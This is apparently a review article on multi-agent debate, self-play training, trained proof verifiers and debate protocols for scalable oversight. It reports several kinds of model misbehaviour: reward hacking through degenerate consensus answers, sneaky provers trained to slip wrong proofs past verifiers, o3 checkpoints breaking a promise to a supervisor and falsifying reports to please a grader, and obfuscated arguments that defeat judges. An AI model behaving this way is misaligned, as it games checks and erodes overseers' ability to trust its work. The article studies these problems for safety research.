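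The theorem assumes that an agent counts answers without weighing the reasons for them. If right answers tend to come with better arguments, and agents respond to the difference, debate can do better. Choi and colleagues measured the possible improvement by preventing any agent that had reached the right answer from changing it. The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose to about 83%, but this method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answers. A usable version, in which agents sometimes copied the previous round's majority, brought debate to about 76%, slightly below the simple vote.

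Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, repeated the comparison with 23 small models and gave both methods the same number of answers. Across four tasks, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, a vote among nine independent answers averaged 84.8%, and a single agent scored 80.4%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because agents had to reread each other's answers.

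### Agreement after debate

Debate may change what agreement between models means even when it barely changes accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing debate with private reflection. In both conditions, three copies of a model answered a question and then reconsidered it for three rounds, but in reflection the software removed the other copies' answers from the messages. The benchmark had 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety, and accuracy could be scored only on those with a reference answer.

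| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already settled before the agent wrote its reasons: debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same: reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

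The gains in accuracy are small, and Llama's could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers became more common with all three models. A developer who accepted only unanimous answers would accept between three and seven more wrong ones per hundred questions after debate than after reflection. They would probably accept more right answers too, since debate makes all kinds of agreement more common.

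For the lower half of the table, Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers. They made each agent answer right after it read its peers' messages, before it wrote anything. With Qwen, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases, so most changes were settled before the agent wrote any justification.

When the researchers separated each peer's message into its reasoning and its stated answer, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence on Qwen. All three models also gave identical text more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, even though authorship has no bearing on validity.

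Longer debates removed almost all of the agents' independence. Batra and colleagues ran some questions for twelve rounds and looked at those on which the agents had initially disagreed. By the end, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters (an r of at least 0.9), while the agents that reflected privately were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Between 94% and 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that reflected privately. In the three-round debates, when a group went from a two-to-one split to unanimity, it adopted the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

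All three models are small, and the experiment used one debate format, so the size of these effects could differ for the best current models.

Disagreement in a transcript is no better as a sign of scrutiny, since it does not show that any model reconsidered its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate opinion questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how often the models reported strong agreement, but the models ended with their initial choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The questions had no correct answers, so keeping an opinion was not a mistake.

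### Where debate helps

Debate has an advantage over voting when a minority holds the right answer and can show why it is right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break the gain over an initial vote into three parts:

gain = hR + uI − vL.

Here h is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and debate corrects a fraction R of these. u is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and debate reaches the right answer in a fraction I of these. v is the remaining share, on which the vote is right, and debate changes the answer to a wrong one in a fraction L of these.

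In one of their experiments, four agents built from Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from several subjects. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so h was 11.7 points. After five rounds of debate and a final judging step, accuracy rose to 76.3%. The share of questions that at least one agent got right had by then fallen to 76.3%, so debate had recovered some correct minority answers and eliminated others.

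Zhao and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the martingale result. They took correct and incorrect arguments by other agents, deleted every stated answer, and matched the arguments in length. Correct reasoning still moved the receiving model further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning did, for both models and both sets of questions, so agents do more than count votes. In a separate comparison across five benchmarks, discussion itself added about two points: applying the final judging step to the initial answers gave 76.5%, while applying it after two or three rounds of discussion gave 78.3% to 78.5%.

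Mixing different models in a team can make a wrong majority easier to overturn. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Yet the mixed teams scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models, because the vote also benefits from the differences between models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that mixing models of similar size rarely beat a debate among copies of the best one.

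The models must also be strong enough to judge the arguments. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning, debate outperformed single-agent methods for mid-strength models, lowered a weaker model's performance and added little for the strongest.

Tools and private information can give reviewers evidence that the original author lacked. *Tool-MAD* (2026) gave debaters different external tools for checking facts and reports gains of up to 35% over other debate systems. But tools alone may not be enough. In a data-cleaning experiment, *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) found no significant benefit from letting a single agent run code to check its own work, but a separate critic with the same ability did help. *VeriHarness* (2026) suggests that a second copy of a model might do better than the first because the second copy starts from a finished answer, tests one claim at a time,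 and can look up a source or redo a calculation for each.

Qian also cites work by Kenton and colleagues from 2024 in which two models debated before a judge that could not see the article they were discussing. Debate beat asking the judge directly, but results were mixed when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Theorems about debate concern this kind of contest before a judge, and studies of models revising answers together provide little evidence about it.

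### Review by a second model

Separate reviews avoid the pull towards agreement, because the reviewers never see each other's reports. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested separate reviews on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%.

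The mixed pair may have found extra errors more because one reviewer was better than because the reviewers were different. On the 29 texts for which all the reviews had worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Of all 150 errors, Claude's review found 56 and GPT-5.4's found 64. If the models had detected errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common and found 96 between them. Instead, they had 35 in common and found 85, so both missed 65.

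Reviewers again had trouble noticing missing functionality. Across the four kinds of review for which Song lists rates by error type, they detected 14% to 21% of these omissions, compared with 35% to 58% of factual errors.

Song lists many limitations. A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared words partly in Korean, although most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. The records of Claude's reviews cannot be checked against raw output, and the pairing that found 56.7% was among the best available. When Song excluded one run because its records may not have been unedited model output, the advantage of a fresh session over the original one shrank to 28.6% against 27.1% and was no longer statistically significant.

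### A proof search with no working approval

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of models trying to solve an open problem with no proof assistant to check the result. In the problem, two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians know that the largest share of erasures such an exchange can survive lies between 3/5 and 2/3, but not its exact value.

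One agent wrote proof attempts, and another decided whether each was presented as a complete proof. Those that were went to three verifiers, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had to approve. A further model extracted lemmas from the attempts and the reviews and stored them in a library for later use. Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

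Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none was approved. Ten of them could not have been approved however good the proof was, because approval had to be unanimous and the software recorded Claude's review as a refusal. In each of those ten cases, the review had either come back in a form the software could not read or ended in an error. The operators had no sign of the problem, because the stored result looked the same as if all three verifiers had considered the proof and rejected it.

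Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. All three claimed that the exact value was 2/3, and Gemini called one "mathematically rigorous". If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. Claude returned a usable review in only two of the twelve cases, so GPT raised the only mathematical objection to at least one of the three attempts.

No expert judged the three disputed attempts, so it is unknown whether GPT was right to reject them. Xu and colleagues also did not have Gemini review those attempts a second time, which might have blocked them too. The case shows how such a system can fail, but three runs, one problem and twelve reviewed attempts are too few to reliably estimate how often it does.

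The library could also store claims without the context they depended on. Of the 93 lemmas it gained, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. A reviewer may assume P, as the proof does, only to show that it leads to Q. This establishes "if P, then Q", but the model extracting lemmas could store Q alone. One stored lemma was "p = 3/7", which may have held only under a premise the reviewer was refuting. Another was a correction to a proof's arithmetic, stored as if it were a general fact about the problem.

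Later agents saw these statements, as 174 of the 1,469 answers the library gave to agents writing proofs cited at least one lemma from a refutation. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to wrong proofs, and some of the 24 lemmas were true but trivial. The other 69 lemmas came from attempts that no panel had approved, so they were not verified either. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a failed review separately from a rejection, and either labelling lemmas from refutations or not extracting them.

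## Does self-play training remove reasoning errors or reinforce them?

In self-play training, one copy of a model sets tasks, another copy attempts them, and a judge scores the attempts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the solver to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and usually adjusts the task-setter to keep the tasks at a useful difficulty. The cycle repeats, sometimes without any human-written questions or answers. Each round makes the errors that the judge penalises rarer and those it rewards more common. The effect of self-play on reasoning therefore depends largely on the judge, which may be the model itself, an outside program such as a proof assistant, or a verifier trained to check arguments.

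### Majority votes as judges

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop in which the solver's own answers decide what counts as correct. A "challenger" writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers match. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers matched, scoring 1 for giving the label and 0 for anything else.

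Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but the solver answers 15 six times and 12 four times. The majority vote makes 15 the label, so training makes 15 more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but reinforces an error that is already the model's most common answer.

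Huang and colleagues measured how many labels were correct in each round, using answers from Google's Gemini as the reference. They also tried using a single model for both roles.

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Average maths score, two models | Correct labels, one model | Average maths score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
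| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The model, Qwen3-4B, had scored 42.6 before self-play. Label accuracy was higher in a separate check with GPT-4o but also fell, from 79% to 69% to 63% over three rounds. The questions also got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

Wrong labels do not fully explain the eventual fall in scores. The two-model system kept improving until fewer than half its labels were correct, but a much smaller model began to decline when about 71% were still correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose diversity or amplify its biases. A successor, *R-Diverse* (2026), attributes the collapse partly to questions that only appear diverse.

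In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model prolonged training on existing questions, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the most common answer among 32 attempts. On two sets of mathematics problems, its best results were about as good as those from training on the true answers. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because all the attempts at a question then agree.

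Rewarding a model when its answer matches its other attempts can reinforce errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received a reward of 1.0 because every other attempt also ended in 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behaviour, and found that two other methods of rewarding a model from its own output also collapsed.

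Keeping only questions on which the answers agree does not remove errors that all the answers share. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about videos and obtains the correct answers by running code. Across eight attempts at each of 7,420 questions, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer on 52.5% of the questions. On 14.8%, all eight attempts gave the same wrong answer.

Shafayat and colleagues found that they could avoid or delay collapse by stopping early, training on the easiest third of the problems, or taking all the labels from the original model. Early stopping requires some true answers to detect when accuracy has peaked, but 1% of the data was enough. Labels from the original model keep the target from drifting, but they preserve that model's errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer refinements, including one that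 intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that consensus still gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

### Outside programs as judges

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check the solutions. If a task asks what a short program prints, the checker compares the model's prediction with the actual output, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if the model gives it ten times. The check does not detect faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, or assess whether the problem was worth solving.

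A more reliable judge did not always produce a better model. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 46.4, while R-Zero raised it to 49.9 despite its faulty labels. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero did better with one of the four models, scoring 16.0 to R-Zero's 11.1. Absolute Zero trained on coding and R-Zero mostly on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

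Dong and Ma's 2025 self-play theorem prover, STP, uses Lean to check proofs. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a "conjecturer" that proposes statements just beyond the prover's current ability, and a prover that attempts both these and the original training theorems. Only proofs that Lean accepts count as successes, so a persuasive but invalid proof gets no credit. But Lean does not check whether a theorem is useful for training, and *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster on particular topics even when the starting topics are varied.

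Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, studied this weakness over much longer runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each unsolved theorem, a conjecturer wrote an easier related problem, and the solver tried it eight times. The conjecturer's reward was 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, but the reward was zero for problems the solver never solved and for the easiest 30%.

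With this reward alone, the conjecturer drifted towards long statements whose parts were joined by "or". Nearly all its conclusions eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% in the original set, and they were almost ten times as long. Such problems can be poor practice. To take a simplified example, the statement "x² ≥ 0, or a difficult claim about x is true" follows from its first part alone, so Lean correctly accepts a proof that ignores the difficult claim, and the solver learns nothing about it. In the experiment, the conjecturer produced many more solvable problems, but these did not help the solver with the original theorems.

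Bailey and colleagues therefore added a "guide", another copy of the model, to score each practice problem for relevance and clarity. The guide kept the problems similar in form to the originals and raised the projected share of theorems the solver would eventually prove from 65.5% to 67.1%. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the theorems than a version almost a hundred times larger solved in four attempts at each. The guide can score a problem wrongly, but this only wastes practice, because Lean still checks every proof.

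Models can also exploit a program that checks whether code meets a specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model may write a weak or vacuous specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be as long as the input, a program that returns the list unchanged will pass.

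### Trained verifiers as judges

Most arguments in ordinary language cannot be executed or checked by Lean as they stand, so researchers train models to judge them. In an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers together with "helpful" provers, which wrote correct solutions for the verifier to accept, and "sneaky" provers, which tried to get wrong solutions accepted. The verifiers became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure judged the helpful provers' solutions more accurately but the sneaky provers' solutions less accurately. This shows that training against a verifier can also teach a model to write errors that people miss.

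A 2026 successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, uses one model to solve the problem and another to turn the solution into a proof that is easier to check. The sneaky model receives the correct answer, so it can argue for a different one without first solving the problem.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. When the verifier gave a score s′ to a proof that the experts had scored s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the error it described did not exist.

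To close it, the researchers trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. Including its ratings in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. The meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so the gain partly measures how well the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

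The proof generator had its own problem. When it assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both the proof and an accurate self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The verifier scores the proof, and the generator's self-assessment scores well only if it agrees with the verifier and gives good reasons. The reward therefore favours honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier correctly scores a wrong proof 0, the generator can earn 0.24 by admitting the error and nothing by claiming success. If the verifier mistakenly scores that proof 1, the generator can earn 1.00 by claiming success but only 0.76 by admitting the error.

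In the last two rounds of training, software labelled all the new proofs without human help. It ran the verifier several times on each proof and used meta-verification to check any errors the verifier reported. A proof received the top score if no run found a confirmed error, so an error that every run missed would enter the training data as correct reasoning. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts who graded the finished model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

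More advanced mathematics is harder to verify. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 888 machine-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. When choosing the proofs, the researchers favoured those on which a model's repeated checks disagreed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 27%, and it rejected only 55% of the invalid proofs for reasons that matched the experts'. Of the 112 invalid proofs GPT-5.5 accepted in the researchers' error analysis, 99 contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments, or structural errors, such as missing parts.

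Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert labels, rewarding it for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts. They also required eight separate checks to accept a proof before it passed. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the false acceptance rate fell from 48% to 15%, while the share of valid proofs accepted rose from 76% to 79%.

The eight checks accounted for only the last part of that improvement, lowering the false acceptance rate from 23% to 15%. Independent checks would have lowered it far more, but a single verifier repeats many of its errors from one check to the next.

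A verifier can also keep learning during self-play. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the verifier is a judge that learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. It learns to prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt. This avoids training the judge on its own verdicts. The system improved for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another earlier method declined after two. However, the preferred answer only tends to be the better one, and it may still be wrong. The judge also started as an existing model for scoring answers, so it had a standard of quality before self-play began.

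### Learning to please the grader

A generator may also learn what its judge rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

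In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap widened similarly in a second test, on falsifying reports.

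The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions matched the grader's preferences more closely. The increase was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main tests.

Højmark and colleagues warn that a model seeking a flawed grader's approval will pursue what looks correct over what is correct. Their experiments concerned coding and honesty, so extending the warning to proof verifiers is an inference. If it does extend, training could raise a verifier's false acceptance rate, because that rate depends on which wrong proofs the verifier receives.

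Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong proofs with an obvious gap, but 50% of those that hide the gap in a long calculation. If 92% of a generator's wrong proofs have obvious gaps, the overall false acceptance rate is about 5%. Training against this verifier rewards hidden gaps far more often than obvious ones. If the generator eventually hides the gap in every wrong proof, the rate rises to 50% with no change in the verifier.

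Developers therefore need to measure the rate again on the trained generator's proofs, using experts or a proof assistant not used in the reward. They cannot detect the problem from training scores, because a generator that has learned to satisfy the verifier behaves just like one that has learned to write correct proofs in cases where the verifier is right.

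## What can be proved about debate and other prover–verifier protocols?

Training against a verifier can teach a model to write wrong arguments that the verifier accepts. Researchers have therefore looked for protocols in which a dishonest model can't gain from a wrong argument, or can't get one accepted. Their theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the verifier and each side's computing power.

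### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier check a claim that it could not judge alone. Suppose a colour-blind person cannot tell two balls apart, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, because they cannot see the coin, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, the colour-blind person can be nearly certain that the colours differ.

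In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues stress that soundness must hold even against a prover that has read the verifier's code. They also require the verifier to do less work than an honest prover, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself. Shamir proved in 1992 that such protocols exist for every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the time needed grows exponentially.

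Shamir's result requires a task with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the result does not hold in general when the task depends on a "black box", something the verifier can consult but not look inside. Human judgement is a black box. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, but nobody can write down the rule for deciding.

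The theory also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues note, that the verifier carries out every check exactly, which a language model may not do. *Trust but Verify* tested ordinary language models as verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and the models' verdicts were close to chance. More rounds of questioning would not help such a verifier, because they reduce its error only if it can recognise mistakes.

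### Debate between perfect players

Debate can handle black-box judgements because it adds a second prover, which tries to expose the first one's errors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for which optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer.

Their example of perfect play in a game with a limited number of turns, such as Go, shows why. Suppose two models give opposite answers to whether Black can force a win from some position. The model that answered yes plays Black, the other plays White, and the judge looks only at who won. If Black can force a win, a perfect player of Black wins whatever White does; otherwise, a perfect player of White prevents Black from winning. The result therefore settles the question, although the judge has seen only one of an enormous number of possible games.

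An efficient judge working alone can answer only questions in P, those that an efficient program can solve. A judge who receives one written argument can answer questions in NP, those for which a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. If debaters can answer each other over many rounds, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Lengthening the question from a thousand characters to a million only doubles that logarithm.

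Both results assume that the debaters play optimally. If the model playing White misses the one move that would save the game, the judge will wrongly conclude that Black could force a win. For many problems in PSPACE, no known method finds optimal play in a realistic time. The judge must also evaluate the final position correctly.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules for AI debaters, a copy of the model is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant.

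Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has many steps, a few of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A fast test shows the number is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime and supports this with two subclaims: it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and RSA-2048. One of the subclaims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell which range held a factor could keep halving the range. The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 correct choices would be enough to factor the number.

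Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that the primality test is much easier to check than the absence of factors. But for every physics question they were studying, they could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer that they couldn't distinguish from an honest argument for the right one.

One method of arguing for an answer starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. The debater never has to learn which subclaims are false, so even an honest account of its beliefs would not reveal the flaw in the argument.

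Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments and found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. They considered that level of confidence unrealistic.

Obfuscation greatly weakens the 2018 theorem when debaters have realistic computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such debates can be trusted only on problems in MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker may also use random choices. In practice, they conclude, a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or so robust that many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false.

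Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks steps at random would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding the error. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 100 steps were wrong, 29 random checks would be enough.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by limiting the work an honest debater must do. Their 2023 theorem covers any task that a procedure can complete in T steps, some of which may require a human judgement. The honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

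One of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples is a long contract written by a model. Suppose the model also writes a million-step argument that the contract does what the client wanted, and one step is wrong. An honest opponent can work through the same million steps and point to the mistake, and a person then rules on that step alone. If every step is right, a dishonest opponent has no mistake to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human judgements that vary randomly, and formalised its main theorem in Lean.

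This protocol prevents obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. A debater who claimed that RSA-2048 had no factors would have to show every division, and there are far too many to write out. But the requirement also rules out many honest arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be short while the version people could follow is too long for the model to produce. Similarly, an expert who recognises a pattern at once may need hundreds of pages to justify the conclusion to a layperson.

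### Prover–estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol meant to keep debates short without rewarding obfuscation. An earlier preprint of the full proof contained an error in its main theorem, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected in July 2026.

The prover answers a question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly. The estimator only has to express reasonable doubt, whereas the opponent in earlier debate protocols had to find the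 flaw.

The rounds count down from d to 0. In round k, the prover's payoff is

ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (v − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and s is +1 if the prover said it was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, v is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, software draws true or false values for the subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities, and v is 1 if those values would make the current claim true and 0 otherwise. These rounds test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Because ρ is greater than 1, the stakes rise towards the end. The prover also receives an initial payoff of ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ if a value drawn from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

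Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator's output also specifies that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover picks a subclaim at random and calls its probability too high. If a person then judges the subclaim, the prover gains 0.9 if it is false, which happens one time in ten, and loses 0.1 otherwise. The prover's average gain is zero, whether it calls the probability too high or too low. It could gain on average only if it had information about the flaw that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect.

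The theorem has two halves:

- Completeness: an honest prover expects a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance for error.

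A prover that lies on 30% of questions can therefore earn on average at most 70% of the honest amount, plus η. This soundness bound holds without the stability assumption, though the protocol may then reject good arguments. The bound applies only to average payoffs, so a judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

### The stability assumption

An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim from its true value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the subclaims change together in the most damaging way.

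Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug. If 80 of 120 studies do, an estimator would have to reject about 20 of the 80 to overturn the majority, which means giving each supporting study about a 25% chance of being wrong. The conclusion then changes with probability 1, which is four times the error in each subclaim, so ρ is 4. An honest prover can easily exploit an error of 25 percentage points.

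An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is far less stable. If all ten are true, a dishonest estimator can deny the conclusion by claiming that exactly one is false and giving each a probability of 90%. Each estimate is off by only 10 points, so ρ is 10. If every subclaim needs ten others, the errors can shrink to 1 point at the next level and 0.1 at the one after. An estimator facing an obfuscated argument would give the same probabilities. When the protocol can't distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one, it rejects both.

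This affects how much training the models need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that about ρᵈ debates are enough to produce a useful training signal. With three levels (d = 3), that is roughly 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10. Choosing among ten subclaims at random at each level would take about 1,000 attempts to find a single flaw. Most mathematical proofs are fragile, since one false lemma can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

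The number of subclaims per round, q, also has to be small for the estimator's required computing power to be "comparable" to the prover's. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 article, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. A judge could always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano had described was how to accept the honest ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved their original examples. Her two remaining hopes were that obfuscated arguments might be rare, or that a better protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one.

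Irving agreed with Barnes and called for more experiments with people and for data sets designed to reveal obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, replied that many people had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness, and that the theorem should matter to them. Pfau also thought debate's practical value would depend on how much it costs to train and how often models can find stable arguments, which nobody has measured. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many useful arguments resemble the drug studies rather than a long proof.

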